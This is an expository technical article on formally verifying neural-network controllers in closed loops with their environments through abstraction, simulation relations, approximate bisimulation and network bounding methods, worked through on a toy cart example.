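# Using Abstraction to Formally Verify Learned Controllers in Complex Environments

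## What has to be proved: a controller, a model of its surroundings and a property

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers developed it for circuits, communication protocols and software, and now also apply it to machines whose behaviour comes partly from training, such as cars, drones and robots steered by neural networks. The trained part, called the learned controller, is a decision rule that maps what the system observes to an action. No programmer wrote this rule, and people cannot easily interpret its thousands of numerical parameters, so inspecting it does not establish whether the machine will behave safely.

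Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual formal verification procedure as a computation with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The output is yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is an execution that violates the property. The environment model describes mathematically how the surroundings change in response to actions and disturbances. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that writing this model out makes the assumptions behind the proof explicit. A controller's environment is whatever it acts upon, just as a device driver's environment is the operating system.

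### The closed loop

The controller maps an observation to an action. The action changes the surroundings, which produce a new observation for the controller. The controller and the environment model running together form the closed loop.

Proving something about a network by itself is a different task from proving something about the whole system, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats the two as separate lines of research with separate tool competitions. A typical result about a lone network is that its steering output stays below ten degrees for every input in some range. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the car stays on the road, because small steering errors can add up over many steps of motion. Seshia and colleagues argue for stating the property for the whole system. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is fairly easy to write in mathematics and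 mentions no learned component, whereas it is unclear what a formal specification of "recognise pedestrians correctly" would look like.

The state of a system is the list of quantities that, together with future actions and disturbances, fixes what happens next. For a simple car it might be position, heading and speed. The state space is the set of all possible states. Environment models differ in how they treat what happens from one state to the next:

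- In a deterministic model, a state and an action allow exactly one next state.
- In a nondeterministic model they allow a set of next states, with no probabilities attached, and a proof has to cover every one.
- In a random (or stochastic) model they give a probability distribution over next states.

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) uses a frozen lake as an example of nondeterminism. An agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. Whichever direction its network selects, it may slide that way or to either side, so each action has up to three outcomes. The modeller does not need to know how often each slip occurs, but the analysis is pessimistic because the proof must hold for the worst sequence of slips, however unlikely. A probabilistic model avoids that pessimism but needs a distribution that someone has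 to justify. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) also distinguishes uncertainty that more data could reduce, such as an imprecisely measured friction coefficient, from disturbances that no amount of observation can remove.

Many of the controllers in this field are networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). This function is piecewise linear, and so is a network built from such units and weighted sums. The input space divides into regions, and on each region the whole network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant. This makes exact reasoning about a ReLU network possible, but the number of regions makes it difficult. An adaptive cruise control benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper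 on verifying neural feedback systems, has a controller with five layers of 20 units. Each of these 100 units can be on or off, which gives 2^100 combinations in principle, though far fewer occur.

### A running example

Consider a cart on a straight track. Its state is one number, the position x, and it is safe while x lies in [-1, 1]. Writing x' for the position one step later, the cart moves by

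x' = 1.2x + u(x) + w,

where u(x) is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. Without control the cart drifts outwards by a fifth at every step. Starting at 0.5 with no disturbance, it passes through 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864 and is off the safe stretch, at about 1.04, on the fourth step.

The learned controller is a network with two ReLU units and no added constants. One unit has input weight 1 and outputs max(0, x). The other has input weight -1 and outputs max(0, -x). The output weights are -0.7 and 0.7, so

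u(x) = -0.7 max(0, x) + 0.7 max(0, -x).

When x is positive or zero, the last term vanishes and u(x) = -0.7x. When x is negative, the first term vanishes and what remains is 0.7 times -x, which is again -0.7x. The two linear pieces happen to line up. Substituting gives the closed loop:

x' = 1.2x - 0.7x + w = 0.5x + w.

Unless stated otherwise, w is nondeterministic and can take any value in [-0.1, 0.1] at each step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes a harder cart benchmark, in which a network trained to imitate a conventional controller must keep an actuated cart in a safe region over a given time interval. The toy version is simple enough to solve by hand, which gives a correct answer to check any method against.

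### Kinds of property

The simplest property is safety, which means that the system never enters a bad state. If the cart's position x is in [-1, 1], halving it gives a value in [-0.5, 0.5], and the disturbance shifts that by at most 0.1, so the next position is in [-0.6, 0.6]. This is inside the safe stretch, so the same argument applies to every later step and the cart stays safe forever.

Safety alone is often too weak a requirement, because a parked car satisfies it. A common richer task is to reach a goal while avoiding danger. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that must reach a target region without hitting obstacles. Suppose the cart must come within 0.25 of the centre without leaving [-1, 1]. Repeating the calculation above bounds its distance from the centre by 0.6 after one step, then 0.4,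 0.3 and 0.25. The cart therefore reaches the goal within four steps from any safe start, whatever the disturbance.

When the disturbance is random, the answer may have to be a probability. Samari and colleagues note that verifying a stochastic system means computing the probability that the property holds, or bounding it tightly. Suppose w follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 instead of staying in [-0.1, 0.1]. A cart at x = 1 then moves to 0.5 + w and leaves the safe stretch if w exceeds 0.5, which happens with a probability of about 0.6 percent. Because w has no upper limit, a cart that runs forever will eventually leave. A useful claim therefore bounds the probability of failure over a stated number of steps.

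Ordinary sentences about behaviour over time are easy to misread, and a computer cannot check them. Temporal logic expresses them exactly. It takes true-or-false statements about a single state, such as "x is in [-1, 1]", and combines them with the time operators next, always, eventually and until. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and get to the break room at least once. "Again and again" becomes "always eventually", which means that at every moment another visit still lies ahead. The cart's second task becomes "x is in [-1, 1] until x is in [-0.25, 0.25]". In the standard definition, "until" also requires the cart to reach the goal, so a cart that stayed safely at x = 0.5 forever would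 violate the formula.

Verification is harder when the property has no time limit. Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every closed loop of a ReLU network and a piecewise linear environment, whether the system eventually reaches a given kind of state. Their proof encodes a Turing machine's tape in the digits of the state variables, so a general method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. With a limit of k steps, the question becomes decidable but still takes a lot of computation. Particular systems, such as the cart, can still be easy to verify.

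### Testing and verification

Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, and checks what happens. It can be much more sophisticated than random trials. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that search a simulator for failures or estimate how probable they are. Manganaris and colleagues call the search for a violating run falsification, and point out that it can handle more realistic systems because it needs fewer assumptions. But failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Suppose training had left the cart's network with a fault that appears only when x is between 0.93 and 0.94. Thousands of runs that start near the centre would never trigger it.

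Verification covers every run that the model allows, including those nobody thought to try, but its guarantees don't extend to runs outside the model. In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a university course on model checking, Katoen (2007) warns that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system", and concludes that testing the real product remains an essential complement. The safety proof for the cart, for example, assumes that w never exceeds 0.1 in size. A shove of 0.6 when the cart is at 0.9 would put it at 1.05, even though the proof would still be correct for the model.

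### Checking a finite system, and why the cart is not one

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can do the whole proof. Model checking treats each state as a point in a graph and each possible move as an arrow. For a safety property, the model checker starts from the initial states, follows every arrow, stores each new state, and stops when it finds a bad state or has no new states left. The path to a bad state is the counterexample. For properties containing "eventually", it also looks for loops in which the system could stay forever without reaching the goal.

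Katoen shows how model checking catches errors that people miss. Three small programs share a number x, which starts at 0. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when it equals 200. The model checker stored 12,609 states and found that x can fall below 0, although the programs appear to keep it between 0 and 200. When x is 200, the subtracting program can check that x is above 0, but before it subtracts, the resetting program sets x to 0. The delayed subtraction then makes x equal to -1. An ordinary test would produce this exact ordering only by chance.

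This search fails for the cart, even though the cart is far simpler. There are infinitely many positions between -1 and 1, and each has a whole interval of possible successors, so the list of new states never runs out. Abate makes the general point that continuous state spaces, together with randomness and nonlinear motion, prevent most existing model checkers from handling such systems directly. Checking only the 201 positions spaced 0.01 apart is still testing, because it leaves the positions in between unchecked.

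The standard remedy is coarse-graining, which divides the state space into finitely many cells and treats each cell as a single state. The result is an abstraction, a simpler model that a model checker can search in place of the original. The modeller draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could move to some state in the second, so a safety proof for the abstraction also holds for the original. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a trained network has to drive a car up a steep hill. It divides the car's position and velocity into a 100 by 100 grid, giving 10,000 cells. An abstraction is monolithic when one finite model covers the joint state space of the whole system. The number of cells in such a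 model multiplies with every added variable. In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), which models the heating of a building, the monolithic computation failed to converge beyond ten rooms.

### What a verification claim has to state

Saying that a controller "is verified" means little without specifying what was proved and under what conditions. The quadrotor benchmark in *Closing the Loop* shows how much detail this takes. The drone has twelve state variables. It starts at the origin without rotating, with each velocity and each angle anywhere between 0 and 1. The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 units. The task is to prove that one position coordinate and all three angles stay within [-1, 1] for 20 steps of length 0.1, and the proof would not cover any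 later steps.

On Mountain Car, Peper and colleagues compared ways of drawing the arrows between cells. When they drew a box around everywhere a cell could lead, they verified 83.6 percent of the cells from which a much finer analysis indicated that the car succeeds. When they drew arrows only for moves seen in about 1.4 million random samples, they verified 90.0 percent, but with a weaker guarantee. The guarantee is, with 99 percent confidence, that the moves the sampling missed make up less than 1 percent of the total probability, and one of those missed moves could lead to failure.

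A claim that someone else can judge therefore states:

- the model, with its state variables, equations, starting states and permitted disturbances (for the cart: x' = 1.2x + u(x) + w, any start in [-1, 1], and any w in [-0.1, 0.1]);
- the controller, down to its exact weights, since retraining produces a different function (the two-unit network above);
- the property, including its time limit if it has one (x stays in [-1, 1] at every step, without limit);
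- the method, and whether it covers every behaviour of the model or only a sample (a bound on the next position, valid for every x and w);
- the result, with its error or confidence (yes, with no error term; for a random disturbance, a bound on the probability of failure; for a sampled model, a confidence level as well).

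## Choosing a coarse model that preserves the property

A coarse model helps only if results about it also hold for the original, which a general resemblance does not ensure. Samari and colleagues distinguish infinite abstractions, which keep a continuous state space with fewer dimensions, from finite ones, which replace it with a finite set of cells. An engineer needs a formal relation between those cells and the original states to transfer a result from a finite abstraction.

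### The abstraction map and the arrows

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, worked out such a relation for computer programs and circuits. It starts with an abstraction map h, which assigns every original state s to a cell h(s). For the cart, take four cells:

A = [-1, -0.5], B = [-0.5, 0], C = [0, 0.5], D = [0.5, 1].

A fifth cell, "out", contains every position beyond the safe stretch. Neighbouring cells share an endpoint, so h must assign that point to one of them, say the right-hand one, but the choice doesn't change the arrows.

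The coarse model has an arrow P → Q if there is at least one pair of states s and s' with h(s) = P, h(s') = Q and s → s'. Labels are assigned with the same caution, so a cell counts as a starting cell if it contains any starting state, and as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.

The cart moves by x' = 0.5x + w, with w anywhere in [-0.1, 0.1], so the arrows follow from halving each cell and widening the result by 0.1 on both sides:

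| Cell | Range of 0.5x | Range of the next position | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [-0.5, -0.25] | [-0.6, -0.15] | A, B |
| B | [-0.25, 0] | [-0.35, 0.1] | B, C |
| C | [0, 0.25] | [-0.1, 0.35] | B, C |
| D | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.15, 0.6] | C, D |

No arrow leads from A, B, C or D to "out". A model checker that starts in these cells therefore never reaches an unsafe cell, and the abstraction is safe.

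This graph has only the arrows that the rule requires. Extra arrows would make it less precise but still sound, while a missing arrow could hide a real failure. This matters because the exact set of arrows often takes too much computation to find, especially when a large network's outputs over a cell are hard to bound.

### Why safety carries over

By the arrow rule, each move in the original system has a matching arrow in the abstraction, so a run s0 → s1 → ... → sk becomes a path h(s0) → h(s1) → ... → h(sk). For example, the cart's run 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 becomes the path D, D, C, C. If a run is unsafe, meaning that sk is an unsafe state, its path leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one. So if the abstraction has no such path, the original system has no unsafe run.

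The argument does not need each state to have exactly one cell. It works for any simulation relation, which is a pairing of original states with abstract states that meets these conditions:

- every original starting state has an abstract starting state as a partner;
- partners agree on the facts that the property mentions, such as "safe";
- if s and P are partners and s can move to s', then P has an arrow to some partner of s'.

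Alur, Henzinger and colleagues explain simulation as a game in *Alternating Refinement Relations*. One player makes a move in the original system, and the other has to answer with a matching move in the abstraction. If the second player can keep answering forever, the abstraction simulates the original. With cells built by the arrow rule, the second player can always answer by moving to the cell that contains the new state.

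### Properties of all paths and of some path

Clarke and colleagues proved the same result for the much larger class of properties that make a claim about all paths, such as "every run stays safe" or "every run eventually reaches the goal". The abstraction contains a counterpart of every original run, and possibly other paths, so a claim that holds on all its paths also holds on all the original runs.

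Claims that some path exists do not transfer in this way, because the path may be one of the extra ones. For example, D has an arrow to itself because a cart at 1 with w = 0.1 moves to 0.6. The abstraction therefore contains an endless path D, D, D, ..., in which the cart stays in D forever. But a real cart in D is at 1 or less, so it is at 0.6 or less after one step and at 0.4 or less after two, which means it leaves D within two steps. The move from D to D is possible only from 0.8 or above, and it ends at 0.6 or below, so the cart cannot repeat it. The abstraction allows the repeat because it treats all of D as one state.

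Because of the loop, "Some run stays in D forever" is true of the graph but not of the cart, so transferring it would be an error. "Every run eventually enters B or C" is true of the cart, but it fails in the graph, where the model checker returns the endless loop as a counterexample. The cart cannot produce that loop, so the counterexample is spurious and the result is inconclusive. Cell A has the same kind of loop, so repairing the result requires splitting both D at 0.8 and A at -0.8.

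Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes weak from strong preservation. Under weak preservation, a property that is true of the abstraction is also true of the original, but one that is false of the abstraction may be true or false of the original. Under strong preservation, a property is true of the abstraction exactly when it is true of the original. Weak preservation is enough for a safety proof, but it can mislead someone checking for deadlock, a state with no next move. Showing that a next move exists only requires finding some path, and the abstraction may contain transitions that the original lacks, so a deadlocked state can appear to have a next move. Clarke and colleagues advise proving a stronger property instead, that the system makes progress on every path.

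Which cells to use depends on the property. The single cell [-1, 1] is enough to prove safety, because no move takes the cart out of it. Even four cells are too few to prove that the cart comes within 0.25 of the centre, because B and C each contain positions both inside and outside the goal.

Clarke and colleagues ran into the same issue with a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. They replaced one of the two factors and the result by their remainders on division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 in turn. The product of these divisors is 110,880, which exceeds the 65,536 possible results, so the remainders together determine the answer. The whole check took just under half an hour on a workstation of the time, while checking the same formulas without abstraction was impractical. But a circuit that always reported "overflow" would also have passed. Remainders don't show how large a number is,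 so they used a second abstraction, which kept only each number's approximate logarithm, to check that the circuit reported overflow when it should.

### Bisimulation and its approximate version

Bisimulation gives strong preservation. It requires the original and the abstraction each to match every move the other can make, so an arrow from cell P to cell Q must be available from every state in P. The cart's graph fails this test, because a cart at 0.6 cannot follow the arrow from D to D.

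Clarke and colleagues found that requiring an exact match usually left very little room for simplification. Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, notes that only a restricted class of continuous systems has an exact finite bisimulation. Approximate bisimulation relaxes the requirement by letting paired states differ by up to a fixed distance ε. Whenever either system moves, the other must have a move that keeps them within ε.

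The cart shows where ε comes from. Build a second finite model whose positions q are the multiples of 0.1 from -1 to 1. Its disturbance is -0.1, 0 or 0.1, and it rounds each new position to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Suppose the cart and the model are at most ε apart. In one step:

1. halving both positions reduces the gap to at most ε/2;
2. the nearest model disturbance differs from the real one by at most 0.05;
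3. rounding adds at most another 0.05.

The new gap is at most ε/2 + 0.1, which is no larger than ε when ε ≥ 0.2. In the other direction, the cart can copy the model's disturbance exactly, so the gap is even smaller. The two systems are therefore approximately bisimilar with ε = 0.2. *Linear time logic control of linear systems with disturbances* (2012) gives a general inequality of this form for stable linear systems, with terms for contraction, input error and grid spacing.

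The contraction is essential because, without its controller, the cart multiplies every gap by 1.2, and no ε satisfies the inequality. The general condition is incremental stability, which means roughly that runs from different starting points converge when they receive the same inputs. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proves that every system with a global form of this stability has an approximately bisimilar abstraction at any chosen precision. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Pola and Tabuada, 2007) extends the approach to systems with disturbances.

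### Tightening the property by epsilon

Since the real system can be up to ε away from the model, the model has to satisfy a stricter property. Girard shrinks the safe set by ε and proves that a controller that keeps the model inside the smaller set yields one that keeps the real system inside the full set. For the cart, the smaller set is [-0.8, 0.8]. The model stays in this set if it starts there, because the largest position it can reach from 0.8 is 0.5. Every starting position of the real cart in [-1, 1] is within 0.2 of a model position in the smaller set, and the gap never exceeds 0.2 afterwards, so the cart stays in [-1, 1].

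A target region also shrinks by ε, and an obstacle grows by ε. This can make a true property unprovable. The cart's goal of [-0.25, 0.25] shrinks to [-0.05, 0.05], which contains only the model position 0. A steady disturbance of 0.1 can keep the model away from 0 forever, so the check fails even though the real cart always reaches its goal. If positions and disturbances are both spaced 0.02 apart, ε falls to 0.04 and the goal becomes [-0.21, 0.21]. The model then reaches it within six steps if ties round towards zero, two more than the direct calculation gave, because of the approximation.

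Abate describes an alternative that leaves the property unchanged and adds the error to the model as further nondeterminism. If either method is inconclusive, the engineer builds an abstraction with a smaller ε and tries again. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) lets the error vary from state to state, so a model can be precise near a boundary and coarse elsewhere.

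### Alternating simulation, for choosing actions

When the learned controller is fixed, its actions are already part of the closed loop, and an ordinary simulation relation is enough. It is no longer enough if an engineer uses the abstraction to choose actions, for instance to design a backup controller. Extra transitions that represent disturbances still only make the problem harder, but those that represent choices are dangerous because a plan might depend on a move that the real machine cannot make.

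Alternating simulation treats choices and disturbances separately. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) uses a definition that compares each original state x with its corresponding abstract state. For every action available in the abstract state, there must be an action at x such that every outcome the environment can then produce matches some outcome of the abstract action. The name comes from the alternation between "for every" and "there is". When this condition holds, any controller designed on the abstraction has a valid counterpart in the original system.

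The real controller derived from a coarse model may need more information than the machine has. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) gives examples in which the controller needs the exact state, because the right action differs within a cell. The paper proposes a stricter relation, feedback refinement, under which one action must work for every state in the cell. The machine then only has to identify its current cell and look up the action.

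Using one action per cell can widen the range of successors. On D, the cart's network outputs -0.7x, which varies with position, and the successors lie in [0.15, 0.6]. If the action is fixed at -0.5 throughout D, the uncontrolled motion of 1.2x spreads the successors over [0, 0.8], a range almost twice as wide. Calbert and colleagues warn that where nearby runs move apart, constant actions can add so much nondeterminism that the abstract problem has no solution.

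### What to coarsen, and what can go wrong

Grouping states into cells is the most familiar kind of coarsening, but computing only where a cell's centre goes can miss arrows. The centre of D is 0.75, and its successors lie in [0.275, 0.475], so this shortcut misses the arrow from D to D. Labelling a cell by its centre can also give the wrong result. A cell covering [0.9, 1.1] has a safe centre, but it must count as unsafe because it contains unsafe states.

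Rounding actions to a finite list makes them coarser, and the proof then covers the rounded controller. It applies to the original network only if the model includes the rounding error. If the cart's list has a spacing of 0.2, each action is off by at most 0.1, which raises the bound on the total disturbance to 0.2 and keeps the next position within 0.7 of the centre. The alternative is to deploy a controller that is already coarse. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers with a finite partition of inputs and a finite set of actions, which avoids much of the work of bounding a network over continuous regions.

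Modelling time in discrete steps can cause subtler errors, because a system can be safe at every sampling instant and unsafe in between. Suppose a vehicle at position 0.95 is moving outwards at speed 1 and braking at rate 2. Its position after time t is 0.95 + t - t². It is at 0.95 when t = 0 and t = 1, but at t = 0.5 it is at 1.2, outside the safe stretch. *Closing the Loop* defines its unsafe states at discrete steps, so a result in that framework does not by itself rule out such an excursion.

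In *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation*, Li, Liu and Ozay (2015) distinguish the reachable set, the possible states at one instant, from the reachable tube, all states passed through during an interval. They require a safety label to hold throughout a margin around each cell's representative point, and the margin must be wide enough to cover the motion between samples. They also leave the operator "next" out of their temporal logic because continuous motion has no next moment. A wider margin makes the label requirement harder to meet, and in a numerical example in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023), the margin grew as the sampling interval increased from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds.

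Even a fixed sampling interval is an idealisation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) verifies a controller that acts continuously, but acknowledges that real systems run neither continuously nor at a perfectly fixed frequency.

Imprecise or slow sensors give the controller a coarse observation, so the model should not assume that the controller receives the true state. If the cart's sensor is off by up to 0.05, the network's action is off by up to 0.035, and the bound on the next position rises from 0.6 to 0.635. Li and colleagues handle sensor errors and delays by enlarging each cell before computing where it leads, which adds arrows but keeps the abstraction sound. A coarse observation can also merge states that need different actions. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) tests for this by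 checking whether all states that share an observation have a common action whose loss is within an allowed limit.

### How state aggregation in reinforcement learning differs

Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to collect as much reward as possible, also groups states to make problems smaller. It usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which each state and action gives a reward and a probability distribution over next states. Bisimulation also applies to these processes. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as equivalent if every action gives them the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states.

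Exact equivalence is rare, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study grouping similar states. Each group's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over its members. In one version, two states may share a group if, for every action, the best long-run reward achievable after taking it differs by at most ε between them. The small model's best policy then loses at most 2ε/(1 - γ)² in long-run reward when used in the original model, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 20 out of a possible 100. At ε = 0.01 it is 200, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum possible loss.

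This bound holds from every starting state, but it limits the loss of expected reward, which is an average over runs, so it doesn't show that each run is safe. Suppose the imagined fault between 0.93 and 0.94 throws the cart off the track. That interval makes up 2 percent of D, so with equal weights the averaged model gives a 2 percent chance of failure from D, even though a cart at 0.935 is certain to fail. The arrow rule would instead require an arrow from D to "out", and the safety proof would correctly fail.

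Abel and colleagues' similarity condition would forbid this grouping if the failure lost enough reward, but someone would have to check the condition at every state, including those between 0.93 and 0.94. In deep reinforcement learning, a network usually learns the grouping from data. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes methods that train the network to match a measure of how far two states are from being bisimilar. Even if the average error on the training data is small, the error may be large at a state the data did not include.

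## Putting the neural network into the coarse model

To draw the arrows out of a cell, an engineer must know every action the network can take there. This was easy for the cart because its network equals -0.7x everywhere. A larger network has no such short formula, so the engineer computes a set that is certain to contain all its actions in the cell. Making the set too large can only add arrows, so the abstraction stays sound.

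### Interval propagation

The cheapest method pushes ranges of values through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum z, and each of its inputs has a known lower and upper bound. The lowest possible z uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. The highest possible z does the opposite. ReLU never decreases, so if z lies in [L, U], the unit's output lies in

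[max(0, L), max(0, U)].

The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the cart example, each unit outputs a value in [0, 1] over the single cell [-1, 1]. The output weights turn these ranges into [-0.7, 0] and [0, 0.7], so the action lies in [-0.7, 0.7]. This happens to be exactly the range of actions the network can take, but it is not enough for a proof.

### The dependency problem

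The next position is 1.2x + u(x) + w. Bounding the three terms separately gives [-1.2, 1.2], [-0.7, 0.7] and [-0.1, 0.1], which add up to [-2, 2]. That range extends far outside the safe stretch, so the check fails even though the cart is safe.

To reach 2, the cart would have to be at x = 1 for the first term and at x = -1 for the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it keeps only the range of each term and ignores that both depend on the same x. This is called the dependency problem, and it also arises inside a network wherever later layers recombine units that share an input.

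Keeping the action as a function of x solves this problem. With u(x) = -0.7x, the next position is 0.5x + w, which lies in [-0.6, 0.6], so the proof succeeds with one cell.

Smaller cells also help. For the cart, interval propagation overshoots the true range on each side by 0.7 times the cell width. On D = [0.5, 1] it gives [-0.2, 0.95], while the true range is [0.15, 0.6]. That adds a false arrow from D to B, but none to "out", and the same is true of the other three cells. Interval propagation therefore proves safety with four cells but not with one. But halving the cell width in every direction doubles the number of cells for one state variable and multiplies it by 64 for six.

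### Linear relaxation

A larger network is not one linear function, but linear functions can bound it from above and below. If L ≥ 0, a ReLU unit outputs z exactly, and if U ≤ 0, it outputs 0. The difficult case is L < 0 < U, where the unit could be on or off. There,

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z - L)/(U - L),

where s is any slope between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. Substituting these bounds backwards through the layers gives two linear functions of the network's input, with the true output always between them.

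On the cart's cell [-1, 1], both units could be on or off. The bounds that matter for the highest next position are ReLU(x) ≥ s·x and ReLU(-x) ≤ (1 - x)/2. Substituting them into the network gives

u(x) ≤ -0.7s·x + 0.35(1 - x),

and adding 1.2x and the largest disturbance gives

x' ≤ (0.85 - 0.7s)x + 0.45.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.3 - 0.7s, so whether the proof succeeds depends on the slope s. With s = 0 the bound is 1.3, which is too loose. With s = 0.5 it is 0.95, which is tight enough, and with s = 1 it is 0.6, the exact answer. The lower bound is symmetric.

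The CROWN family of tools works this way. Its current leading member, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For a network with m layers of n units, bounding every unit by back-substitution takes on the order of m²n³ multiplications, compared with mn² for intervals. With five layers of 20 units, that is about 200,000 multiplications instead of 2,000, and a graphics processor does either almost instantly.

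Other tools preserve dependencies by using a different shape of set. A zonotope represents every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie in [-1, 1]. If the cart's position is e and its disturbance is 0.1f, its next position is 0.5e + 0.1f, so the two contributions of e combine correctly. A star set adds linear constraints on the unknowns, which lets it represent the output of a ReLU network exactly if the tool splits the set wherever a unit could be either on or off.

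### Exact encodings

An exact method considers both cases of every undecided unit. Akintunde and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A unit with input z in [L, U] and output r gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ U·δ, r ≤ z - L(1 - δ).

If δ = 1, these constraints force r = z and z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, they force r = 0 and z ≤ 0. To check the cart, the engineer adds the equation for x', the ranges of x and w, and the violation x' ≥ 1, then uses a solver to look for values that meet all the constraints. None exist, because x' is at most 0.6. A second check with x' ≤ -1 completes the proof. If the solver had found a solution, it would have been a concrete counterexample.

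If δ may take fractional values, the constraints reduce to the linear relaxation above, with the same upper line. Solvers typically start from this easier problem. If it is inconclusive, they fix one unit as on or off, tighten the bounds and try again, a procedure called branch and bound. With n undecided units there are up to 2^n combinations, so good values of L and U help because each unit whose sign they settle halves that number. On cell D, for example, both of the cart's units are already settled, so no branching is needed.

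Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers address the same question by combining logical case analysis with arithmetic. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set is NP-complete. A solution is easy to check, but no known polynomial-time method always finds one or shows that none exists.

In practice, the "exact" approach is also subject to numerical error. The solver that Akintunde and colleagues relied on to handle rounding treats a constraint as satisfied if the error is below one millionth. Such errors could affect a property that holds by a very small margin, but not one that holds by a wide margin, like the cart's.

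### Running the network at every state of a finite model

An engineer has to combine bounds on the network with the environment model, unless that model is already finite. The frozen lake, for instance, has only nine tiles, so the engineer can run the network once on each reachable tile, keep only the arrows for the action it selects, and pass the resulting graph to an ordinary model checker. The tool COOL-MC does this for probabilistic models, using the model checker Storm. The result is exact for the finite model, and the network can have any architecture because the method uses only its outputs.

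This requires running the network once for every reachable state, which becomes impractical when there are many variables or many possible starting states. Running the network only at each cell's centre would be unsound, for the same reason that following only the centre can miss arrows.

### Predicate abstraction with solver calls

Predicate abstraction builds cells from true-or-false statements about the state. For the cart, the predicates x ≤ -0.5, x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0.5 produce the cells A to D. m predicates can produce up to 2^m cells, although many combinations are contradictory. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2021) applies this to networks that choose from a list of actions. For cells P and Q and an action a, it uses a solver to check whether P contains a state in which the network selects a and a leads into Q. If so, it draws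 an arrow from P to Q.

Repeating this question for every pair of cells is expensive, mostly because each query contains the whole network. Vinzent and Hoffmann therefore run cheaper tests first:

- Is the action possible anywhere in P?
- Could it lead from P to Q if the network's choice were ignored?
- Does an answer exist if whole-number variables may take fractional values?

A "no" to any of these rules out the arrow. The last test can use Marabou, an SMT solver built for neural networks. If Marabou returns a fractional state, such as a position of 3.4, the problem can be split into positions up to 3 and positions from 4, and each part searched until a whole-number state is found or ruled out. Another option is to skip the exact test and keep the arrow.

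They tested the method on Racetrack, in which a car drives on a 35 by 12 grid. The car has two position variables, two velocity variables and nine possible accelerations. Their four networks each had two hidden layers, with 16, 24, 32 or 64 units per layer. They placed the predicates by hand and used up to 1,000 random starting states, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

The relaxed test was nearly as precise as the exact one. In the experiment that varied the number of starting states, the relaxed test produced visibly more cells only for the smallest network with 30 predicates. After the first 100 starting states, adding more barely increased the number of reachable cells or the run time, which is the method's main advantage over running each starting state separately. Coarser cells did not always save time, because a larger cell makes each question about the network harder to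 answer.

The study measured only how the computation scales and did not report whether any of the networks drove safely. It also simplified the problem by assuming that accelerations never failed and checking for collisions only where the car landed, so a car could jump over a wall between two steps. A later dissertation abstract by Vinzent, also titled *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, extends the method to actions with several possible outcomes. It reports that the method can outperform both listing every reachable state and encoding whole runs, but is practical only with the tests that need less computation. The user still had to supply the predicates. Choosing them automatically is harder than in ordinary software because they have to separate states in which the network behaves differently.

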